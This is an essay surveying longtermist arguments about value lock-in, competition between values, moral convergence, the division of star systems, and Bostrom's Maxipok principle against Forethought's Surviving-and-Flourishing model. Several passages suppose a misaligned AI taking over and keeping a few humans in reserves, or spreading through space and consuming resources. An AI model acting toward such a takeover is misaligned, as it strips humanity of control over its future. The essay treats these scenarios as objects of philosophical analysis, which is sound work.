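MacAskill replies that many sceptics already make the kind of judgement they say is impossible. If misaligned AI took over, it would probably build a growing civilisation, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long term must believe that this civilisation would be worse than ours. He sees no strong reason to make that comparison but refuse to compare a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance. A sceptic could answer that human societies resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI civilisation, but MacAskill thinks human-run futures could still differ greatly in value. His reply shows that some sceptics are inconsistent, but they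 could resolve this by giving up their judgement about AI instead of accepting his view.

### Hanson's objections to lock-in

Competition might erase early choices. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he thinks MacAskill confuses two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid other values. Alternatively, nobody might take over, and long competition between many groups might make the fittest values the most common. People today might be able to decide who takes over, but they would have much less say in the outcome of a long competition, because that depends on how well each set of values competes.

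Hanson doubts that immortality would make a takeover likely or keep values stable. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, yet programmers keep altering it and it tends to stop working well. Hanson thinks only a single AI suddenly leaping far ahead of everyone else comes close to producing a permanent takeover, and he has long been sceptical of that scenario. Even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

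These examples show that immortality alone is not enough for stability. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, which is why they also propose resets, tests and majority votes. Software changes largely because people edit it or replace the systems it runs on, and an institution devoted to stability could do less of both. The point about aliens counts against values lasting forever, but not against their lasting for millions of years. It matters more to anyone who hopes civilisation will last trillions of years, since a billion years would then be at most a thousandth of its lifetime.

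Hanson's most original objection is to MacAskill's remedy. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggested a "long reflection", perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people would debate what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. He also wanted limits on competition between cultures, so that the most aggressive ones would not win by force. Hanson answers that any authority strong enough to impose such limits could also fix values permanently, and he guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulators than through competition. If he is right, MacAskill's remedy could cause the permanent fixing of values that it is meant to prevent. That would be a reason to reject the remedy, but it would also support the claim that present decisions are unusually influential, because the design of world institutions would matter a great deal.

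Hanson also doubts that competition has favoured what people call good. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that early foragers' norms prevented the most destructive conflicts, but that evolution most strongly favoured people who pretended to serve the group while conspiring with allies.

### Carlsmith on values that win by spreading

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) examined whether good values would lose a long competition, assuming that developers could make AI pursue whatever goals they chose. He set aside whether human workers could keep up with machines, because he is confident that they could not. Human values might still do well if AI systems worked on people's behalf, much as parents' love for their children can direct the work of a security guard.

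Some competition leaves everyone worse off. For example, groups racing to settle the universe might burn most of the resources they found, although all of them would prefer a slower race. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding such waste, because every group would gain from an agreement and better technology might make agreements easier to enforce.

He is more worried that the strategy-stealing assumption may be false. This assumption, which he takes from an essay by Paul Christiano, is that people with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. For example, someone who wants to maximise happiness could compete with an AI that wants only paperclips by gathering resources the same way, then using them to create happiness. If every group can do this, none has a built-in advantage, and the groups that start with the most resources should tend to keep the most.

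Carlsmith's main counterexample is a competitor with "locust" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as quickly as possible. Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The other two competitors would not want to copy this, since it would leave them nothing to turn into happiness or paperclips. They also could not bargain with the locusts, because the locusts want only rapid consumption.

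Even a small advantage in growth could erase an early lead. Suppose locusts start with 1% of all resources, and their holdings grow 1% faster than everyone else's in each period. After 100 periods the locusts have only 2.7%, but after 1,000 they have 99.5%. The early division therefore matters if the competition ends soon, but hardly matters if it lasts long.

Good values might have other disadvantages. People who hold them might spend resources protecting frail biological humans, stop to think while less careful rivals pressed ahead, or refuse to lie. They might also use resources to prevent their values from drifting, while rivals didn't care what their successors wanted. Carlsmith gives these as possibilities and doesn't try to measure them.

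Carlsmith also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and A might beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. Competition could then cycle instead of selecting one set of values. A world of locusts also might not be worthless. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and consciousness may come with such intelligence, though he regards this as an open question.

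The obvious remedy is to stop locust-like values from arising or becoming powerful, which could require worldwide limits on reproduction, armies and space settlement. Carlsmith compares this remedy to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He thinks the best futures would probably need much of this control, although it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Hanson sees the same danger in central control, but he and Carlsmith disagree about whether it is worth the risk.

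There is little evidence to decide between these theories. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a keynote talk by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, describes a world with trillions of competing AIs as still underexplored. Researchers have thought much more about a world in which one AI dominates.

### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

Early differences in values would also fade if everyone who thought about ethics for long enough reached the same conclusions. Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have some reason to expect this. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to accept the correct moral view and want to act on it. If so, even a world dictator might well bring about an excellent future. A surprising number of people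 who read early drafts believed this.

One reason for optimism is that people already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disputes are about facts rather than values. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree about them may still have different ultimate aims. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences would both cure diseases today. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a life of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which the second might think a terrible waste.

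People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and slight differences in how they reflect could lead them to very different views as they do more. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but could be far apart after 100 miles.

Past moral progress is another reason for optimism. Most societies have abandoned slavery, and attitudes to women have improved in many places. But people who grew up with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. The changes may also have had causes unrelated to moral truth. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And many reforms happened because the people who suffered campaigned for them, which chickens cannot do and digital minds designed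 never to complain could not do either.

Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and might be better at ethics than any human. But people could choose AI advisers that shared their basic assumptions, as politicians do with human advisers, or ignore the advice. Great wealth might also make people more generous, because selfish wants are easier to satisfy than the wish to help as many others as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that this is weak evidence against the idea, because people after AGI might be millions of times richer than most people are today.

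Their main argument against convergence applies whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct view may seem so strange that few people would want to follow it. They might accept it and do nothing, as many people do when they decide they ought to give more to charity, or they might avoid learning about it. If realism is false, nothing would draw people with different starting points to the same view. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure might disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

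This argument gives more reason to doubt that people will agree on the best possible future than to doubt that they will agree on avoiding terrible ones. It also depends on their earlier conclusion that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If many different societies would be almost equally good, a good future requires much less agreement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise is a more likely route to a very good future. If most people wanted a pleasant society of a familiar kind and a minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each group might then get almost everything it wanted. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of their essay, adds that people would still have to try very hard to reach such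 a future. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 5–10% of its possible value on average. In 2022 MacAskill's estimate was less than 1%.

The early division of resources matters more if groups compromise, because a group that owns nothing has nothing to trade. It would matter less if the groups' moral views converged, unless some groups banned moral inquiry.

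### Change that never settles

On a third view, societies keep changing for as long as they exist. MacAskill, by contrast, has compared society today to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. In Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser calls three claims behind this comparison contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity.

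Drift could continue even if the values inside each institution stayed fixed. If every government used AI to preserve its aims exactly, governments could still form new alliances, split territory or buy each other out. Carlsmith's circular competition would also keep the world from settling, even after everything important had been invented.

Some changes are irreversible, which is a weakness of the drift view. If two groups settle galaxies so far apart that neither can ever reach the other, each may change its government many times without changing which galaxies it owns. Drift within each galaxy would gradually erase the effects of the settlers' values, but not the effects of the boundary between the two groups.

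### Why star systems might be easy to hold

The main reply to the competition argument is that conquest may stop being possible. In the earlier example, locusts gain almost everything only if they can keep expanding for 1,000 periods. If star systems are much easier to defend than to take, expansion stops once every system has an owner. MacAskill argues that the first distribution could then last indefinitely. Owners might sell some systems or give them away, but later ownership would still depend heavily on who had them first.

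Distance is defenders' main advantage. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, would see targets in our galaxy as they were 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a planet on a predictable orbit, but not a space habitat that had changed course in the meantime. A fast projectile could correct its aim on the way, but defenders would have time to push it off course.

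An invading fleet also has to slow down when it arrives, and *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) explains that it cannot count on finding equipment there to help. It must therefore carry fuel for braking, which the attacker must accelerate along with the ship. If each kilogram of ship needs nine kilograms of braking fuel, the attacker has to launch ten kilograms for every one that arrives. A projectile needs no braking fuel because it only has to hit something. *Against the Empire* (2008) similarly argues that the cost of expansion would rise astronomically if others already occupied the sites. But it also argues that interstellar expansion will probably never be cheap, which is a reason to doubt that anyone would settle so much of space.

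Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defenders. The physical argument covers only weapons that people can already imagine. It also applies to a civilisation that has spread out and prepared its defences, whereas humanity still lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

Defence would not help a group that arrived second, either. If two fleets leave together, the slightly faster one reaches every distant star first, so locusts might settle space first even if nobody could win a war there. The speed of light limits this advantage. Over 100,000 light years, a fleet travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive only about 900 years before one travelling at 99%. The slower fleet would therefore arrive first if it left 1,000 years earlier, even though the faster one used far more fuel.

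Past periods in which defenders had the advantage have always ended. MacAskill grants that castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found new methods. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance near Earth towards defence. MacAskill argues, however, that inventions could no longer upset the balance after technological maturity. For the first division to last, then, defence would have to remain easier throughout the period of rapid invention and at its end. He presents this as plausible but not established.

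### How the first settlers might divide the stars

MacAskill says space settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion because it would take so little energy. He estimates that the Sun's total output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft would carry an AGI and tiny general-purpose robots to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

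A rough calculation for the Milky Way gives a similar answer. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. If the galaxy has 200 billion stars, and each gets a one-kilogram probe:

energy needed ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁷ × 2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁹ joules

The Sun produces about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so this is a little under five minutes of its output. Carrying nine kilograms of braking fuel per kilogram of probe would raise it to about 48 minutes, and if the launchers also wasted 90% of their energy, it would rise to about eight hours.

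Nobody can collect more than a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. At humanity's present rate of energy use, even the five-minute version would take about 180 million years. Using a millionth of the Sun's output would reduce this to nine years, but would require about 20 million times the power people use now. The argument therefore depends on AI causing enormous industrial growth. *Space Sustainability* (2026) calls colonising planets largely "techno-utopian", at least in any useful time frame. That judgement is reasonable for ordinary economic growth, but it does not address the growth that MacAskill expects from AI.

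MacAskill describes three ways to allocate star systems. Whoever arrives first could keep them, an authority could auction them, or everyone could agree on a principle for sharing them. Suppose there are 1,000 star systems and two groups. Group A has 10% of the people, 60% of the wealth and 90% of the spacecraft, and Group B has the rest. Each spacecraft claims one system at a time, all systems are equally valuable, and in an auction both groups spend all their wealth and pay the same price per system.

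| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival | 900 | 100 |
| Auction | 600 | 400 |
| Equal shares per person | 100 | 900 |

First arrival gives each member of Group A 81 times as much as each member of Group B, while the agreed rule gives everyone an equal share. If nobody can take a system by force, the choice between these methods could shape the distribution of power for as long as the stars last. But if the agreed rule counted digital minds as people, Group A could copy its own digital minds until it made up 90% of the population, and would again receive 900 systems.

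80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that agreement may be easiest to reach on questions that are not yet urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. When 80,000 Hours wrote this, it thought fewer than five people were researching space governance with the very long term in mind.

### American dominance in space launch

The United States already has a large lead in reaching space. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the world leader in launch and says that SpaceX conducts five of every six American launches. In a November podcast, Forethought (2026) discussed why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The guests, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, considered whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of space.

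A country that industrialised space first might take the best orbits, learn from more attempts and build with material from space instead of launching it from Earth. The podcast also covered how rivals could fight back by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but refrain from using it.

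Other work suggests that a lead in space launch might not bring control. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) studied American plans for satellites that would shoot down missiles. It found that such a system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, and that Russia and China could easily obtain effective countermeasures. Cheaper launches would lower the cost of the interceptors but wouldn't remove the countermeasures. However, this evidence is about missile defense with near-term technology, and the balance between interceptors and countermeasures could be very different after an intelligence explosion.

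History also suggests that an early lead may not last. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares today's space companies with the European East India Companies, which gained great market power and blurred the line between public and private authority. The British company ruled much of India for about a century, but the British government took over its territories in 1858.

The next advantage might come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one reader thought that the first group to start building one would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that this was probably only 10 to 35 years away. A commenter also questioned whether settling the solar system creates any special advantage, or whether a group with more than half the world's resources would pull ahead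 anyway. If it would, competition on Earth might determine how space is divided before anyone leaves.

### Which assumptions can be tested

For a choice made this century to matter in millions of years, four things would have to be true:

1. Drift would slow almost to a stop. In the two-order example, a one-in-100,000 chance of change per century means about one change every 10 million years.
2. Competition would end, or stop rewarding the values that spread fastest, before it erased the early division of power.
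3. Reflection would not bring all powerful groups to the same values, or some of them would refuse to reflect.
4. People today could judge which lasting outcomes are better, at least slightly more reliably than by chance.

Researchers can already test parts of the first three theories. They can test AI systems for drift, and they can put AI agents that refuse to lie into simulated markets with agents that do lie to see which gain more resources. They can also give AI systems different moral starting points and check whether long debate brings their views closer, although agreement might only reflect similar training. Engineers can compare the costs of attacking and protecting satellites, but researchers can study wars between stars only through calculations.

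Experiments cannot settle the fourth assumption, because it depends partly on what is good. Forecasters could at least check whether they can predict the effects of treaties and constitutions over 30 years, though success would be only weak evidence that anyone can predict effects over 30,000 years.

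## How these reasons compare with the case for reducing existential risk

If a dictator used AI to rule the world forever, people would survive, but their future might be far worse than it could have been. The danger of such a regime is therefore a reason other than extinction to think the present is unusually influential. It is still an existential risk, because the usual definitions count a permanent bad regime as an existential catastrophe.

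### Where lock-in and existential catastrophe overlap

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord also includes an unrecoverable dystopia. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe three existential catastrophes that our species could survive. A stable totalitarian regime might rule the world, evolution might gradually destroy everything of value, or a misaligned AI might take over and conserve humans as we conserve giant pandas.

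The table sorts some examples, with invented figures for how much of the future's value each would destroy.

| Lasting change | Value lost | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone, and no other civilisation replaces ours | 100% | Extinction |
| Misaligned AI takes over and keeps a few humans in reserves | 99.95% | Other existential catastrophe |
| A cruel dictator rules for as long as civilisation lasts | 95% | Other existential catastrophe |
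| A third of all star systems go to groups that waste them | 33% | Smaller lasting change |
| A world government makes every later century a little less free | 5% | Smaller lasting change |

Only the changes in the last two rows are independent of both extinction and existential risk. A coup could belong in either group, depending on who gains power. If a thoughtful ruler held power permanently, the future might lose little of its value, but it might lose nearly all of it under a sadist.

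The sorting also depends on how large a loss counts as drastic. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Trammell, measures a future's value as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, meaning one better than 99.99% of the futures we might get. Its threshold is very strict, and a future counts as a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If the table uses the same scale, the cruel dictatorship would not count as a catastrophe, because its value is 5%.

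### The Maxipok principle

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He had earlier written that utilitarians who want to maximise total happiness should treat reducing existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four".

MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which following Maxipok does harm. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered viruses, and there is a 1% chance that this happens. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also permanently entrench some authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. To compare the options, they split the benefit of an action into two parts:

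benefit = (*P*ₓ − *P*) × *K* + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*)

*P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future if we do. The subscript marks their values if someone takes the action. With *K* set at 100, the world government's benefit is

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Only the first part matters under Maxipok, so the principle recommends the world government. That recommendation would be right if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

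Maxipok would be a good guide if the second part were always close to zero. MacAskill and Assadi think Maxipok's supporters assume this, and they call the assumption Dichotomy. Dichotomy holds that almost all likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, and that nothing we do can produce one in between. Bostrom himself had said that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall into these two groups, and less useful if their value varies continuously. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time.

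That suggestion depends on the moral convergence that MacAskill doubts, for the reasons given in the previous section. Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, which any decent surviving civilisation would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi reply that suffering seems to have no such limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If so, surviving futures could still vary enormously in how bad they are.

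The last defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so a civilisation that misses it achieves almost nothing. Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of people rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most people would probably refuse to swap ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is 1,000 times better. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

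### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

Their two main arguments against Dichotomy apply even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. One is that different groups may divide the resources of space between them. Suppose the best use is 1,000 times as valuable as ordinary uses, and that groups who pursue it own 30% of all star systems. The future is then worth about 30% as much as the best possible one, and it would be worth about 31% as much if those groups owned 31%. People could therefore improve the future gradually by changing how the resources are divided, without preventing any catastrophe.

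A reader in the online discussion of the paper objected that resources might go to a vast number of groups instead of a few. Good and bad territories would then average out, so most futures would have similar value and the most important task would be to survive until the division. This is a good objection if the groups' values vary independently, but it is weaker if one early decision affects them all, such as a rule that gives every star system to whoever arrives first.

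The other argument is that nobody knows enough to be confident in Dichotomy. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely, one in which futures are split evenly between 0 and 100 and one in which they are spread evenly across the whole range. Averaging the two puts a quarter of the probability at 0, a quarter at 100 and half in between, which leaves plenty of room to improve the future in ways other than avoiding catastrophe.

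However, simple averaging is a mistake if much more is at stake on one theory than on another. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a theory on which the best uses of resources are 10 times as good as ordinary ones, a 9% chance to one on which they are 1,000 times as good, and a 0.9% chance to one on which they are 100,000 times as good. Multiplying each chance by its stakes gives 9, 90 and 900. The least likely theory then matters most, and a still more extreme theory might matter even more. MacAskill and Assadi see this result as a reason to distrust this method of comparing moral theories, though philosophers have not agreed on a better one.

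### Replies on behalf of Maxipok

One critic in the same discussion complained that the paper had turned Bostrom's rule of thumb, which can't be true or false, into a claim about the world. MacAskill and Assadi attack the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is among the best overall must also be among the best at reducing existential risk. The critic doubted that Bostrom would have accepted this. One example in which a rule of thumb fails is also a poor reason to abandon it unless another rule works better.

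MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. If there is an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future is then worth on average 10% as much as the best possible one, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.92% would be a large enough change. So would raising the average value from 10% to 10.01%. They also suggest specific policies, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that expire unless governments renew them. But they don't show that people would do better by following this advice than by following Maxipok.

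The critic also replied that most harmful lock-ins would make the future less than a tenth as good as it would have been without them. Such lock-ins would therefore count as existential catastrophes, which Maxipok already recommends preventing. The critic allowed for exceptions, such as a universe divided evenly between a good civilisation and a wasteful one. If this reply is right, the two sides disagree mostly about whether to call the work of preventing lock-ins existential risk reduction.

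Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. As another commenter pointed out, the United States, China and Russia could all promise not to destroy the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values should last. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, was less impressed with Maxipok because people don't know whether slowing AI or pressing ahead would be safer. That uncertainty makes it just as hard to choose policies that improve the values or institutions a lock-in would preserve.

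### The Surviving and Flourishing model

Forethought's model multiplies Surviving (*S*, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century) by Flourishing (*F*, the expected value of the future if we avoid it). In the earlier example, where *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, raising *S* to 100% would add 2 percentage points to the product, while raising *F* to 100% would add 72. Forethought points out that even raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all existential risk.

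The ratio between the two possible gains is

ratio = [*S* ÷ (1 − *S*)] ÷ [*F* ÷ (1 − *F*)]

This is the odds of surviving divided by the corresponding figure for flourishing. Flourishing offers the larger potential gain whenever *F* is lower than *S*. The first four rows of the table use figures from MacAskill and Trammell or the introduction to *Better Futures*, and the other rows show what happens if survival is less likely or the future is better.

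| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect safety | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 45 points | 9 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |
| 50% | 80% | 40 points | 10 points | 0.25 |

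Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. But the ratio stays above 1 even at a 50% risk if Flourishing is only 10%, so the argument depends mostly on whether Flourishing is that low.

The ratio also depends on which futures count as catastrophes. Suppose the 80% of futures that avoid near-total loss are half bad ones worth 2% and half better ones worth 18%, for an average of 10%. If everything below 10% counted as a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one would be only 40%. Perfect safety would then make every future worth 18%, a gain of 10 points over the current average of 8%. Raising only the better futures to full value would add about 33 points. The ratio falls from 36 to 3.3 even though the futures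 are the same, because preventing a bad one, such as a permanent dictatorship, now counts as Surviving instead of Flourishing.

MacAskill and Trammell add that a world that needs saving is probably in poor shape in other ways. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. If someone's work turns out to have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run. The expected Flourishing of the future they saved is then only 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% they would have expected beforehand. The example assumes that safety and good government go together. MacAskill and Trammell also mention one reason why a more dangerous world might have a better future. Very efficient AI algorithms could both raise the risk of an AI takeover and let a good civilisation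 create more value with the same computers.

### How much difference people could make

A large possible gain doesn't help if nobody knows how to achieve it. Suppose a sum of money could remove 1% of existential risk. If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, spending it on Flourishing instead would do more good only if it closed more than about 0.03% of the gap between the expected future and the best one.

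MacAskill and Trammell think that if their case fails, it is probably because existential risk is easier to reduce. People already want to avoid dying. US government figures imply that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, so evidence of danger could lead to much more spending. Few people feel as strongly about how a distant civilisation will use other galaxies, and some would oppose rights for AI systems out of self-interest. A foundation can also stockpile protective equipment on its own but can't write an international law that way. Work that takes years to produce results might come too late if superintelligence arrives soon.

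On the other hand, they guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, so early progress should take less effort. They also expect problems to differ less in difficulty than in size. Suppose each doubling of effort solves another 10% of an ordinary problem. If a problem were ten times harder, each doubling would solve only 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort. They think few problems that seem at all solvable are more than about 100 times harder than others.

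If Flourishing were 100 times harder to improve than Surviving but ten times more neglected, the ratio of 36 would fall to 3.6, which still favours Flourishing, but the ratio of 1.9 in the table's first row would fall to 0.19, which strongly favours Surviving. MacAskill is not confident that Flourishing should have priority, and says only that the two are comparable.

### Why the future might be worth only a tenth of the best

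Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives part of the argument for a low figure. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives, nature has recovered and there is hardly any suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this future, which most people would think close to ideal, could still lose most of its potential value through a single mistake, and that the people living there might never notice.

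For example, they might treat conscious digital beings as property. Or they might give those beings the vote, quickly be outnumbered, and lose whatever is distinctively valuable about human rule. They might act on a mistaken view of wellbeing, perhaps by filling the world with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge. The utopia might also be too small. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so if value grows in proportion to size, even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

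Serious mistakes of this kind have been normal. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and even the victims often didn't see that these were wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the idea by treating the future's value as the product of several factors, such as freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, so one very low factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future. With five factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is about 0.03. Only one future in 1,000 would score above 0.48.

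The factors are unlikely to be independent, because a society wise enough to get one right would probably do better on the others. If all five always had the same score, the average value would rise to about 0.17. The model also counts against the critic's claim that most harmful lock-ins are existential catastrophes, though only as far as this invented model resembles the real world. If a lock-in fixed just one independent factor at a random level below its average, it would destroy more than 90% of the expected value only 10% of the time. If it fixed all five at random and made the future worse than average, it would destroy that much 43% of the time.

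The low figure also has an implication that many people will reject. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles, so a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, we should give it up for a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. They admit that their view is not intuitively obvious.

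Someone could avoid that conclusion by holding that value has a fairly low upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill find most such theories almost as demanding. For instance, if goods and harms have separate limits, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could lose more than half its value because of suffering around one of them. People may also be unsure which kind of theory is right. In one of their examples, common-sense utopia is worth 80% of the best future on each of two theories with a limit, and 0.01% on a third theory without one. The simple average is 53%. If Flourishing were 53% and Surviving were 80%, the ratio would be only 3.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill think fairer methods of averaging would give more weight to the theory without a limit, but draw no firm conclusion.

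A narrow target doesn't by itself make a great future unlikely, since people might aim for it and hit it. The estimate of 5–10% also depends on the argument in the previous section that people with power probably won't all come to want the right things. Even a future worth 0.001% of the best could still be wildly better than the world today, as Moorhouse explained in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026).

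A reader in the thread compared society to a ship, and suggested making it better at finding good waters instead of steering for one small island that it will probably miss. MacAskill similarly recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could guide itself towards the best futures, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks existential risk would probably be very low in viatopia and many futures would still be possible, so moving towards it would improve both Surviving and Flourishing.

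### Who might replace us

MacAskill also thinks extinction is less special than it looks. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, he estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. The chance that it would stay empty is therefore at most about

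0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

If these replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing our extinction does only about a quarter as much good for the very long term as it would if nobody could replace us. If they would be half as good, it does about five-eighths as much. Someone who values humanity for its own sake has no reason to make either reduction, and the deaths of billions of people would matter whether or not aliens later replaced us.

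The argument applies best to a pandemic that kills only humans. A disaster that wiped out all life on Earth would leave only aliens to use the resources in space, and a misaligned AI might spread through space and take resources that others could have used. MacAskill and Trammell accept that if aliens would have used those resources well, an AI that turned them into worthless structures would do more harm than extinction alone. The estimates rest on very little evidence, because we know of only one species that has built a technological civilisation.

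### MacAskill's estimate of one-third

MacAskill expects the variance of the future's value to fall by one-third this century, and he attributes most of that fall to events other than extinction or an AI takeover. Whether that is plausible depends on how good he expects surviving futures to be. Suppose there is an 80% chance of surviving, and that the future is worth nothing if we don't. If surviving futures are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, finding out whether we survive removes only about 5% of the variance. If they are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, it removes 94%. Someone who shares MacAskill's low and uncertain estimate of Flourishing should therefore expect that finding out whether we survive would resolve little of the uncertainty about the future's value.

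In the first case, other events would have to remove about another 28% of the variance for the total removed to reach a third. MacAskill expects lasting institutions, power concentration and space settlement to account for much of that 28%.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's earlier doubts. In 2019 he put the probability that this is the most influential century at only 0.1–1%. If this century settles a third of today's uncertainty, at most two later centuries could settle as much of it, so this one would be among the three most decisive still to come. He could still hold that it is not the most influential, because influence also depends on whether people can steer events. Perhaps much will be settled this century by accident, and wiser people will later be able to do more with what remains. But he now thinks people probably can affect these events predictably, so the estimate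 probably means he has changed his mind.

### Critics who put human survival first

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, fears that reasoning about the value of the whole future could lead people to gamble with human lives. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he warns about utilitarian staff at AI companies, who want the greatest total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems could be much happier than people with the same resources, such staff might conclude that AI should have nearly everything.

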